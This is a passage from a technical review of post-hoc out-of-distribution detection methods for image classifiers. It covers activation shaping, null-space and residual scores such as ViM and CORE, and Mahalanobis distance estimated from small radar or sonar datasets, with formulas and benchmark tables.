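On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SCALE had an AUROC of 81.4% against near unknowns, compared with 79.6% for ASH-S and 75.9% for the plain energy score. Against far unknowns, SCALE and ASH-S both had 96.5%, and the energy score had 89.5%. Xu and colleagues used the 85th percentile, and the AUROC began to fall at higher percentiles. Classification accuracy stayed at 76.2% with SCALE, while ASH-S lowered it to 75.5%. Multiplying h by a positive factor is guaranteed to preserve the order of the logits only if the last layer has no bias b, because the factor does not multiply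 b.

Pruning does not always hurt detection. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone improved on the energy score on ImageNet and both CIFAR datasets. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested the condition behind Xu and colleagues' argument on four benchmarks. The condition failed on three of them, where pruning separated known from unknown images better than rescaling did over a wide range of percentiles. A user cannot check the condition in advance, because checking it requires both known and unknown images.

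### Dependence on the network's architecture

*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested activation shaping on eight networks trained on ImageNet, keeping the settings from the original papers. On the four unknown sets above, ASH-S had an AUROC of 95.1% with a ResNet-50 and 16.5% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The next table gives average AUROCs over a broader group of eight unknown sets. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are convolutional networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers, and Mixer-B uses neither convolution nor attention.

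| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.3 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Energy score | 81.0 | 82.8 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 78.4 |
| ReAct | 86.5 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| ASH-P | 83.0 | 83.8 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 35.9 |
| ASH-S | 90.3 | 88.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 33.9 |

On both transformers, ASH therefore usually gave the unknown image the higher score.

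*CORE* (2026) attributes the failure to the distribution of the activations. ASH assumes the sparse features of a ReLU network, where no activation is negative and a small one means that the pattern the unit detects is weak or absent. Many transformers end with layer normalisation, which shifts each image's feature vector to a mean of zero before applying a learned scale and offset, so many activations are negative. A large negative activation can be strong evidence for a class that gives it a negative weight.

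If the activations are h = (3, 1, −1, −3) and a class has weights (1, 0, 0, −1), the class's logit is 6, and half of that comes from the −3. Pruning all but the largest activation removes the −3 as if it were negligible, which lowers the logit to 3.

Negative values also distort the rescaling factor. With a ReLU, Q is never smaller than Q_p, so r is at least 1. In this example Q is zero, so r is zero and the factor is 1. If every image's activations had a mean of exactly zero, every factor would be 1 and SCALE would reduce to the energy score. The learned scale and offset make r vary again, but it no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread. *Ranked Activation Shift* also identifies unrectified activations as a case in which scaling fails. Pruning seems to cause most of ASH's poor performance, since ASH-P does not rescale and did almost as badly as ASH-S on both transformers.

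ReAct leaves negative activations unchanged, which may explain why it performed better. It beat the energy score on both transformers in the table and did slightly worse than the energy score on Mixer-B.

One fix is to set negative activations to zero when computing the ratio, which keeps the ratio at 1 or more. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method called LTS that does this, then multiplies the logits, instead of h, by the square of the resulting factor. LTS still computes the logits from all the activations.

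Zhao and colleagues propose learning the shaping rule from known images. They divide the range of activation values into 100 intervals and measure how much the activations in each interval contribute, on average, to the top logit of a training image. The rule multiplies the activations in each interval by a number proportional to that average. On the ResNet-50, it reduces large activations, much as ReAct does, and reverses the sign of small ones, which tend to be multiplied by negative weights. It reached an AUROC of 88.1% on the ResNet-50, slightly below ASH-S, and 82.6% on ViT-B/16, where it avoided the collapse.

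Shaping was less useful for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Averaged over three networks, the energy score had an AUROC of 91.2%, the learned rule 88.3%, ReAct 85.2% and ASH-S 84.5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that shaping appears ineffective on smaller datasets, but the results also varied with architecture. On the only convolutional network of the three, ASH-S did slightly better than the energy score, at 94.4% against 93.5%.

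ASH and SCALE in their original form are therefore poor choices for a radar or sonar classifier whose penultimate features can be negative, so the first step is to check for negative values.

### Catalyst

A convolutional network usually produces h by averaging the small grid of values that its last convolutional layer outputs for each channel, which gives one activation per channel. A channel with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a channel with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 both average to 1, so h cannot distinguish a weak response everywhere from a strong response in one place.

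Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, recover some of this information. They take one statistic of each channel's grid (the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum), clip it at a constant c as in ReAct, and add up the results over all channels. The sum γ then multiplies an existing score:

S′ = γ · S, with γ = Σ_i min(s_i, c)

where s_i is the statistic for channel i. In the example above, with c = 3, the two channels add 1 and 3 to γ if the statistic is the maximum. Known images tend to have a larger γ, so the multiplication increases their scores more. Adding γ to the score could work as well as multiplying, but only with a very low clipping percentile that was sensitive to small changes.

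Catalyst worked best with ReAct. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the version using channel maxima and ReAct had an FPR95 of 13.2%, compared with 21.1% for SCALE and 29.8% for ReAct alone. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the version using channel means and ReAct had an FPR95 of 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. Without ReAct, all three versions did worse than SCALE on that network, at 28% to 30%.

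Hassan and colleagues report only small gains over SCALE on near unknowns, with CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknown one. They tested only convolutional networks. Speckle could inflate a channel's maximum, so the mean may be the safer statistic for radar images, but they did not test this.

### The clipping level on small sensor datasets

These results suggest several ways the clipping level could be wrong for radar or sonar data, but all of them are inferences, because the experiments above used photographs.

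A 90th percentile computed from 250 images and 512 units is less precise than it would be if the 128,000 activations were independent. The activations of one image depend on each other, and images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical. Larger classes also have more influence on the percentile. In MSTAR, two vehicle types have nearly 700 training images each and together supply more than a third of the total, so c would largely reflect those two. Giving each class equal weight when computing the percentile would remove this bias.

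A network can also fit a small training set so closely that its activations are larger on the training images than on new images of the same classes. A clipping threshold computed from the training images would then be too high, and clipping would have little effect. Held-out images of the known classes would give a better estimate, but holding them out leaves fewer images for training.

The 90th percentile may not suit a network with few classes. Suppose that each of ten classes uses its own tenth of the units. In any known image, 90% of the activations are then zero, so the 90th percentile lies at the bottom of the active range, and clipping there would erase most of the differences between images. Real features don't divide this neatly, but clipping may have caused a similar loss in a DenseNet (another convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. When Zhao and colleagues clipped at the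 90th percentile, the AUROC fell from 93.5% to 76.5%. Hassan and colleagues, who followed ReAct's procedure for selecting the percentile, measured a rise from 95.4% to 96.6% on the same architecture. The percentile is a likely but unproven cause of the discrepancy, because the two tests also used different groups of unknowns and possibly different trained networks.

Radar classifiers often start from a backbone (the layers before the last one) pretrained on photographs. If its batch normalisation still uses the means and standard deviations computed on photographs, known radar images may produce the activation spikes that ReAct is designed to clip in unknown ones. The clipping threshold c, set at a percentile of the activations on known images, would then be too high to clip many of the spikes from unknown images. A threshold copied from the photograph-trained network could instead be too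 low and clip activations that help identify known targets. It seems safer to update the normalisation statistics on radar images first, and to compute c only after all training has finished.

Choosing p on artificial noise is also riskier with these sensors. Sun and colleagues used pure noise to represent unknown images, and Hassan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to known ones. With speckled images, choosing p this way risks making the score reject known targets in poor conditions, as does fine-tuning with noisy outliers. Images of a held-out class would be a closer substitute for the unknown targets.

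## What scores based on the last layer miss when there are few classes

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the feature h, but they then compute a score from the logits, as the plain energy score does. A part of h that has no effect on the logits cannot affect the energy score, and in a classifier with few classes that part can be most of h.

### The null space of the last layer

Suppose h has d = 512 numbers and the classifier has K = 3 classes. Changing the feature by a vector δ changes the logits by Wδ. The matrix W has three rows, so all the logits stay the same if δ satisfies three equations:

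w_1·δ = 0, w_2·δ = 0, w_3·δ = 0

The null space of W contains the feature changes that leave all three logits the same, and it has at least 509 of the 512 dimensions. If an unknown image's feature differs from a known image's only by a vector in this null space, the two images have the same MSP, maximum logit and energy score, however long that vector is. The MSP also doesn't change when all three logits rise equally, so it misses at least one more direction.

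The same subtraction, d − K, gives the minimum for other classifiers:

| Classifier | Features d | Classes K | Directions with no effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | possibly none |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | at least 1,048 |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 128 | 100 | at least 28 |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 10 | at least 118 |
| Ship classifiers of Awais and colleagues | 384 to 2,048 | 3 | at least 381 to 2,045 |

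Earlier layers that output fewer numbers than they receive have null spaces too. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) shows an image before and after adding strong noise from a network's null space. The two images look quite different, but the network produces the same output for both.

Clipping is nonlinear, so some null-space changes can affect the ReAct score. For example, with three units, two classes, weights (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and no bias, adding the same amount to all three activations leaves both logits unchanged. A known image with h = (3, 1, 0.5) and an unknown one with h = (5, 3, 2.5) therefore have the same logits, 2.5 and 0.5, and the same energy score, 2.63. Clipping at c = 3 leaves the known feature unchanged but turns the unknown feature into (3, 3, 2.5). The unknown image's logits become 0.5 and 0.5, and its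 energy score falls to 1.19.

Clipping doesn't always help. It has no effect on the score if the activations stay below c, or if they belong to units with zero weight for every class. It can even raise the unknown's score if the clipped unit has a negative weight. SCALE's score can also change, because its scaling factor depends on all the activations, including those that cancel out in the logits.

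### With two classes, three scores give one ranking

The sum of the class weight vectors, s = w_1 + w_2 for two classes, determines whether the energy score can differ usefully from the MSP. As explained for the energy score, the updates to these vectors under plain gradient descent cancel in the sum, so only weight decay changes s. Each step multiplies s by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength.

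*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this exponential decay for any number of classes. Its measurements on a convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, match the predicted curves almost exactly.

For two classes, write the logits as m + a and m − a, where m is their average and a is half their difference:

m = (s·h + b_1 + b_2)/2

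The three scores are then:

- energy score: m + log(exp(a) + exp(−a))
- maximum logit: m + |a|
- MSP: 1/(1 + exp(−2|a|))

Once s has shrunk to zero, m no longer depends on the image. All three scores then depend only on |a| and increase with it, so they rank any set of images identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. This also holds after ReAct, because clipping changes h but not W. The identical ranking is derived from the published result that s decays, and is not itself a published experimental finding.

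The derivation can fail if s starts away from zero and training is short. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies s by 0.99995. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes in batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps, after which 2% of the initial s remains. Training on 144 images for 100 passes in batches of 16 takes 900 steps, after which 96% remains. In the second case, m still varies between images, so MSP and the energy score can rank them differently. For example, an image with m = 0 and a = 3 has a higher MSP than one with m = 0.5 and a = 2.8, but a lower energy score (3.0 against 3.3).

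The optimiser also affects the average weight vector. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the updates then no longer sum to zero in general. In the paper's language models, where each word or word fragment is a class, the average weight vector was 63% to 82% as long as a typical one. Dividing all the updates by a shared estimate reduced this to 3% or less. The original estimates were roughly proportional to how often each word occurred, so the average weight vector might also drift away from zero in a radar classifier with very uneven class sizes.

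With exactly two classes, though, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so Adam scales them equally and the updates still cancel. They may not cancel if the software adds the weight-decay term to each gradient before Adam rescales it, because the two sums may not be equal and opposite. The derivation also fails for Liu and colleagues' energy fine-tuning, because its penalties act on the overall level of the logits.

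A user can check the condition by computing s·h for some images and comparing its spread with that of the logit difference. If the spread of s·h is negligible, there is no point in comparing the energy score with the MSP on a two-class problem.

With three classes, the energy score and MSP can rank inputs differently even when s is zero. For example, the logits (4, −2, −2) and (4.2, 1, −5.2) both sum to zero, but the second set has a higher energy score (4.24 against 4.00) and a lower MSP (96.1% against 99.5%).

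### FEVER-OOD

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes the null space as a weakness of the energy score, along with a milder weakness, which is that some directions outside the null space affect the logits much less than others. The singular values of W measure how strongly each direction affects them. If the largest is 2 and the smallest is 0.1, moving h by 5 units changes the logits by a vector of length 10 in the strongest direction but only 0.5 in the weakest. An unknown far from the training features along the weakest direction can therefore have almost the same energy score as a known image.

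Ordinary training tends to create such a direction. When the classifier has no more classes than features, the smallest singular value is at most the length of s divided by √K, where s is now the sum of all K weight vectors. Weight decay shrinks s, and this singular value shrinks with it. The weak direction is then roughly the one that would raise all the logits together. The energy score should detect such a shared rise, but the MSP cannot.

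FEVER-OOD adds a linear layer that reduces h to r numbers before the last layer, and penalizes the inverse of the smallest singular value. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested both changes on networks trained with synthetic outliers, which VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) creates in feature space and Dream-OOD generates as images. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent.

| Known classes and method | Original network | Smaller feature | Smaller feature and penalty |
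|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VOS, r = 96 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VOS, r = 114 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD, r = 100 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 35.9 |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained each setting with a single random seed and, on the CIFAR datasets, reported the best result from several penalty weights. The gains are also weak evidence about the energy score of an ordinary classifier, since every network in the table was trained with outliers.

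Completely removing the null space did not help on CIFAR-10. With r = 10, which gives as many features as classes, the FPR95 rose to 37.2% and accuracy on the known classes fell from 94.9% to 89.6%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that so few features represent the known classes poorly, which would also make the synthetic outliers less useful.

If V is the matrix of the added layer, the logits depend on the original feature through the product WV, which still has only one row per class. So at least 118 of the 128 original directions have no effect on the logits, whatever the value of r. The added layer can change what the network learns, but a score computed from the logits still cannot use the directions that V discards.

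### Neural collapse

A score can instead measure features along the directions that the last layer misses. This helps only if unknown images differ from known ones in those directions, which depends on how training arranges the features.

In a well-trained classifier, the arrangement tends towards neural collapse, a pattern that develops when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, a distance score, list its four properties:

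- The features of each class gather at the class mean.
- Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are equally far apart in angle.
- The weight vector of each class points the same way as its class mean, again measured from the overall mean.
- The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(K − 1). Two means therefore point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. K means span K − 1 dimensions. With three classes and 512-dimensional features, complete collapse would put all the training features at three points in a plane. The weight vectors would lie parallel to that plane, so the other 510 directions would be in the null space, and the features of known images would not vary along them.

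If an unknown image lies outside the plane, its displacement from the plane does not change the logits. A distance to the class means or to the training features can still detect it easily, because known images have no spread in that direction.

An unknown mapped into the plane has no such displacement. The logits already determine its position there, so distances add no information, although a distance-based score may make better use of that position. If the feature lands on a class mean, no score computed from h can separate it from a known image. This could easily happen with an unknown tank that resembles a known one. Training favors discarding differences that do not help separate the known classes, which may include the differences between the two tanks. Scores computed from earlier layers might still detect them.

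Kim and Yoon note that complete collapse is rare with finite data and normal training, although features move towards it well before that point. Overfitting to a small dataset can distort distances as well as ReAct's clipping level. The training features may nearly collapse while the features of new images of the same classes remain spread out, so distances that look large relative to the training features may be normal for known targets.

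### Null Space Analysis

Null Space Analysis, the method of Cook and colleagues, measures how much of the feature lies outside the null space:

NuSA(x) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖, with P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

The matrix P removes the null-space component of h, so the ratio is 1 if h has no such component and 0 if h lies entirely in the null space. A randomly oriented feature vector has a low ratio when there are few classes. With 512 feature dimensions and three classes, only 3/512 of its squared length lies outside the null space on average, so the ratio is about 0.08.

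The original method adds the ratio to the training loss for each fully connected layer, so it is not post hoc. As described, minimising the loss lowers the ratio for known images, but the test procedure rejects images with a low ratio. The training term therefore pushes known images towards rejection, a contradiction that anyone implementing the method needs to resolve.

Cook and colleagues tested the method by treating some CIFAR-10 classes as known and the rest as unknown. They trained a small network on features from a WideResNet, and the added term barely affected its accuracy. On average across all 252 ways of choosing five known classes, Null Space Analysis detected unknowns better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than a nearest-neighbour distance and two other methods. The WideResNet had already been trained on all ten classes, so its features could separate the "unknown"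 classes better than features in a real application would. Another group has since tried the method on sonar (see the radar and sonar results below).

The ratio can also work without special training. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) computed it for BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. When the out-of-distribution images were photographs of textures, the ratio had an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 86.9% for the best score based on logits or probabilities. But the ratio ignores which class the image resembles, and Wang and colleagues developed ViM to use that information as well.

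### ViM

ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds one logit for an imaginary "unknown" class. It gets that logit from the part of the feature that does not fit the main pattern of the training features:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the last layer no longer needs the bias b.
2. Find the D directions that account for most of the squared length of the shifted training features. Together they form the principal subspace.
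3. Remove the part of the test feature that lies in this subspace. The remainder is the residual, and its length is R(x).
4. Multiply R(x) by a constant α, which is the average maximum logit on the training images divided by their average residual length.

The result, αR(x), is the extra logit. Its softmax probability alongside the ordinary logits measures how unfamiliar the image is. Reversing the sign and removing a monotonic transformation gives an equivalent score:

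S_ViM(x) = S(x) − αR(x)

ViM is therefore the energy score minus a penalty of α times the residual. Suppose α = 3 and a known and an unknown image both have the logits (6, 1, 0), which give an energy score of 6.01. If the known image has a residual of 1.8 and the unknown image has a residual of 3.5, their ViM scores are 0.61 and −4.49.

Wang and colleagues compared the scores on BiT, using four sets of unknown photographs. OpenImage-O is a varied set they checked by hand, and ImageNet-O consists of images selected because they fool detectors. The first three rows show AUROCs in per cent.

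| | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.8 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 63.6 | 78.5 |
| Residual alone | 80.6 | 97.7 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 91.5 | 98.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 90.9 |
| Average residual length | 5.04 | 8.16 | 4.65 | 5.16 | |

The combined score, ViM, beat both of its parts on every dataset. It did less well on iNaturalist, where two scores that do not use the residual reached 91.5% and 93.0%. Wang and colleagues link this to the small residuals of the iNaturalist images. A penalty on the residual cannot detect an image that has almost none, so this result is the closest evidence in their tests for the problem of unknowns mapped into the subspace of the known classes.

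On ViT-B/16, ViM raised the average AUROC only from 94.9% to 96.2%. That network has more classes than features, so its last layer may have no null space, which would leave less for the residual to add. But the energy score already performed well, partly because the network was pretrained on a much larger set of photographs, so this result only weakly supports the null-space explanation.

The choice of D is harder with few classes. *In or Out?* (2023), which re-examines how researchers test detectors on ImageNet, sets D to half the number of features when a network has fewer than 768, so 512 features give D = 256. Wang and colleagues also mention the number of classes as a natural choice, which would give D = 3 for a ship classifier. They found that D mattered little over a wide range, but only on networks with 1,000 classes.

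With D = 256 and three classes, at least 253 directions lie in both the principal subspace and the null space. A change along any of them affects neither the residual nor the logits, so ViM cannot detect it. With D = 3, few if any such directions remain, but the residual includes much more of the normal variation between known images, such as changes in viewing angle.

Too few training images can also make the score fail. The 144 images of the MATD aircraft dataset span at most 144 dimensions, so a principal subspace with D = 256 contains all their features. Every training residual is then zero, and computing α requires dividing by zero. With somewhat more images than dimensions, the training residuals are nonzero but probably much smaller than those of new images of the known classes, which makes α too large. Setting α on held-out images of the known classes would reduce this problem. ViM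 has been tested on some specialised imagery, including plankton, but the ImageNet results don't show how to set D or α for a few hundred images.

### A residual for each class

ViM uses only the length of the residual, and the same principal subspace for every class. *CORE* instead uses the direction of a residual that depends on the predicted class. It removes the part of h that points along that class's weight vector, then computes the cosine between the remainder and the average remainder of the class's training images. A high cosine means that the image resembles the class in ways that the class's logit does not measure. The final score is the sum of this cosine and the energy score, each standardised on known images.

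The remainder is larger than the null-space component. With 512 features and three classes, it covers 511 dimensions, up to two of which still affect the logits of the other classes, so the paper's description of it as "everything the classifier discards" is not quite accurate. The two parts of the score come from perpendicular directions, but their values can still be correlated, and the measured correlation was 0.30 to 0.40. Perpendicularity therefore does not establish the paper's claim that the two parts fail almost independently.

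CORE needs only a mean direction for each class, and about 13 training images per class were enough on ImageNet. Across five networks trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, its AUROC averaged 84.9%, compared with 80.6% for the energy score and 83.6% for a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every feature to the same length. Needing so few images makes CORE attractive for radar and sonar, but all five networks had at least 100 classes.

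## Fitting a Mahalanobis distance, including from few images

Unlike CORE, the Mahalanobis distance needs a mean for each class and the spread of the training features in every direction. A few hundred images may be too few to estimate that spread.

### The procedure

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the score for trained classifiers. The basic version has five steps:

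1. Pass all N training images through the network and record the feature h_i of each.
2. Average the features of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every feature the mean of its own class, and compute one pooled covariance matrix C from the deviations u_i = h_i − μ_c:

   C = (1/N) Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ

4. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each class mean:

   D_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

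5. Take the smallest of these distances and reverse its sign, so that familiar images score higher:

   S_Maha(x) = −min_c D_c(x)

Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each squared displacement by the variance in its direction. Suppose a class mean is at (0, 0) and the two features are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 0.25. The point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, and the point (0, 2) has 2²/0.25 = 16. Both points are 2 units from the mean, but known images often differ from the mean by that much in the first feature and almost never in the second.

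When features are correlated, the same rule applies along the eigenvectors of C. If l_j is the displacement along eigenvector j and λ_j is the variance in that direction, then D = Σ_j l_j²/λ_j.

### Whether the classes are Gaussian

A single covariance matrix is appropriate if every class has the same shape, and the distance describes that shape fully if the classes are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues justify both assumptions from the form of the softmax classifier. If each class follows a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a shared covariance C, the exact class probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of h, with weights w_c = C⁻¹μ_c. A trained classifier's output layer has the same form, so its features might follow such Gaussians.

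A softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian classes, because class densities of the form g(h) exp(w_c·h), scaled to a total of one, also lead to a softmax, whatever the shape of g. Lee and colleagues found that picking the class with the smallest D_c was about as accurate as the softmax on three datasets. This is good evidence that the class means are well separated, but little evidence of the shape of the classes.

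In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein tested the assumptions. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the features of a Gaussian class would all have nearly the same length. In a SwinV2-B transformer trained on ImageNet, the lengths varied far more than a Gaussian model predicts, within and between classes, and the deviations from the class means had heavy tails. The classes also differed in spread. A ViT-B/16 trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation came much closer to the Gaussian model. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of the NINCO unknowns on the SwinV2-B and about half as many on this ViT, although the SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier.

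For equally common Gaussian classes, Morteza and Li show that log Σ_c exp(−D_c/2) matches the log density of the data up to a constant. The ordinary score, the distance to the nearest mean, uses only the largest term of this sum, so it does not match the density exactly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores' AUROCs differed by at most 0.03 points, because one class is usually much closer than the others and its term makes up most of the sum.

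### Extra layers, perturbed images and learned weights

Lee and colleagues' best results come from a longer procedure with three additions:

- Several layers: they fit separate class means and a separate covariance at the end of each block of layers, which gives a score M_ℓ for each layer ℓ.
- Input perturbation: they change every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇M(x)), and then score the altered image.
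- Learned weights: the final score is Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ, where a logistic regression trained to separate known from unknown images sets the weights α_ℓ.

The table shows their effect on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data. ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, is a softmax score computed with a high temperature and a similar perturbation.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
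|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 13.5 | 96.7 |
| Distance, penultimate features only | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| Distance with perturbation | 7.7 | 98.3 |
| Distance with several layers | 8.6 | 98.4 |
| Distance with both | 3.6 | 99.1 |

The basic distance beat the MSP but not ODIN, so the full method's lead over ODIN came from the additions. Lee and colleagues tuned these on 1,000 images from each pair of known and unknown datasets. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this produces a separate set of weights for every unknown dataset, and gives all layers equal weight instead. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the layer weighting because tuning biases a detector towards the unknowns it was tuned on. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) sets ε to zero when no unknown images are available, because there is then no principled way to choose it.

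Lee and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are known images altered slightly to mislead the classifier. Detection often remained about as good, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against house numbers, the FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) reports a similar decline in performance for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC against photographs from Tiny ImageNet was 97.4% when the tuning included such photographs and 71.9% when it did not.

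An operator with no images of unknown targets can use the penultimate features alone with ε = 0, or add the distances from other layers with equal weights. With equal weights, the widest layers dominate the sum, because under the Gaussian model the squared distance of a known image averages about d in a layer with d features. Standardising each layer's distance on held-out known images would correct this.

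### The directions that detect unknowns

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that the classes share a covariance, because the last layer compares h with each weight vector largely by angle. The features of a class therefore tend to spread along a ray from the origin, in a direction that differs between classes. The two researchers wanted to know why the Mahalanobis distance works anyway.

They split the sum Σ_j l_j²/λ_j into parts for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, again with house numbers as the unknowns. All 512 directions together gave an AUROC of 93.9%. The nine directions with the most variance gave 88.1% on their own, and the other 503 gave 94.1%. In a related classification test, the nine leading directions gave 94.1% accuracy and the other 503 gave 20.5%.

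Most of the detection performance therefore came from directions that are nearly useless for telling the known classes apart. This fits the account of neural collapse in the previous section, since ten class means span nine dimensions. Kamoi and Kobayashi also replaced the class means with one overall mean, ignoring the labels completely, and got an AUROC of 93.9%.

House numbers are an easy case because they look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern with a closer pair in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the unknown one. The unknown images were farther from the class means only along the 120 directions with the most variance. Known and unknown images had similar distances along the remaining directions, which were so numerous that they outweighed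 the useful ones in the total distance. The AUROC was 75%.

Low-variance directions may therefore be useful for detecting a change in the general look of an image, while high-variance directions may be useful for detecting a change of class. This reading is tentative because the two experiments also used different networks and known sets. If it is right, an unknown tank in a radar image that resembles the training images is closer to Ren and colleagues' case.

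### Fewer images than features

Suppose a dataset has 250 images in five equal classes and the network has 512 features. Within each class, the deviations from the class mean sum to zero, so the 50 images give at most 49 independent directions. The rank of C is therefore at most 5 × 49 = 245. The estimated variance is zero in at least 267 directions, so C has no inverse.

Software can use the pseudo-inverse instead, which inverts the nonzero variances and gives the other 267 directions no weight. An unknown image can then lie any distance from the class means along those directions without affecting its score. But no training image deviated from its class mean in those directions, so a large displacement there should be the most suspicious.

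If the rank is exactly 245, the training scores also can't distinguish typical training images from unusual ones. The distance rescales the features so that every training image is at the same squared distance, 245, from its own class mean.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of the covariance in a language task. Their network sorts chatbot requests by intent, the kind of thing the user is asking for, and the unknowns are requests with other intents. They trained it on five examples of each of 12 intents, so they had only 60 examples from which to estimate the covariance of 768 features. The AUROC was 85.0%. It rose to 98.9% when they computed the covariance from about 30,000 examples without retraining the network, so the features were good enough and the poor covariance estimate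 had caused most of the loss. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

Lee and colleagues reported that the distance stayed accurate when they trained on fewer CIFAR-10 images. That test is less severe, since the full training set has 5,000 images per class.

### Slightly more images than features

Once N − K exceeds d, the covariance matrix usually has an inverse and the software gives no warning, but the distances can still be badly wrong. In an example with d = 64, N = 105 images are split into K = 5 equal classes of n = 21. Dividing by N − K = 100 in step 3, instead of by N, removes the bias from the covariance estimate.

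For the training images, the average follows from algebra alone. Adding up all their squared distances to their own class means gives

Σ_i u_iᵀ C⁻¹ u_i = trace(C⁻¹ Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ) = trace(C⁻¹ (N − K) C) = (N − K) d

The average is therefore (N − K)d/N = 100 × 64/105, or about 61.

A new image of a known class did not help to determine μ_c, so its deviation from μ_c also includes the error in μ_c. This multiplies its covariance by 1 + 1/n. Nor did the new image help to determine C. For Gaussian features, a standard result on the inverse of an estimated covariance says that C⁻¹ is on average too large by a factor of (N − K)/(N − K − d − 1). Multiplying these factors gives the average squared distance of a new image:

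(1 + 1/n) · d · (N − K)/(N − K − d − 1) = (22/21) × 64 × 100/35 ≈ 192

With Lee and colleagues' division by N, both averages are 5% higher, at 64 and 201.

The inverse is too large because the covariance underestimates some variances and overestimates others. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the estimates here will range from about 0.04 to 3.2. Dividing by 0.04 multiplies a squared displacement by 25. The training images avoid most of this inflation because the variances were estimated from those same images.

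That contribution also limits how large a training image's distance can be. An image with deviation u adds uuᵀ to (N − K)C, and the other n − 1 images of its class, whose deviations sum to −u, add at least uuᵀ/(n − 1) more. So no training image can have a squared distance above (N − K)(1 − 1/n), which is 95 here. Under the Gaussian model, about 99% of new images of known targets exceed 95. A threshold set just high enough to accept every training image would therefore reject almost every known target the operator later encounters.

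More images reduce the problem slowly. The table applies the same two formulas to other sizes.

| Features | Classes | Images | Average, training images | Average, new known images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 105 | 61 | 192 |
| 64 | 5 | 255 | 63 | 88 |
| 64 | 5 | 1,005 | 64 | 69 |
| 512 | 10 | 2,500 | 510 | 647 |

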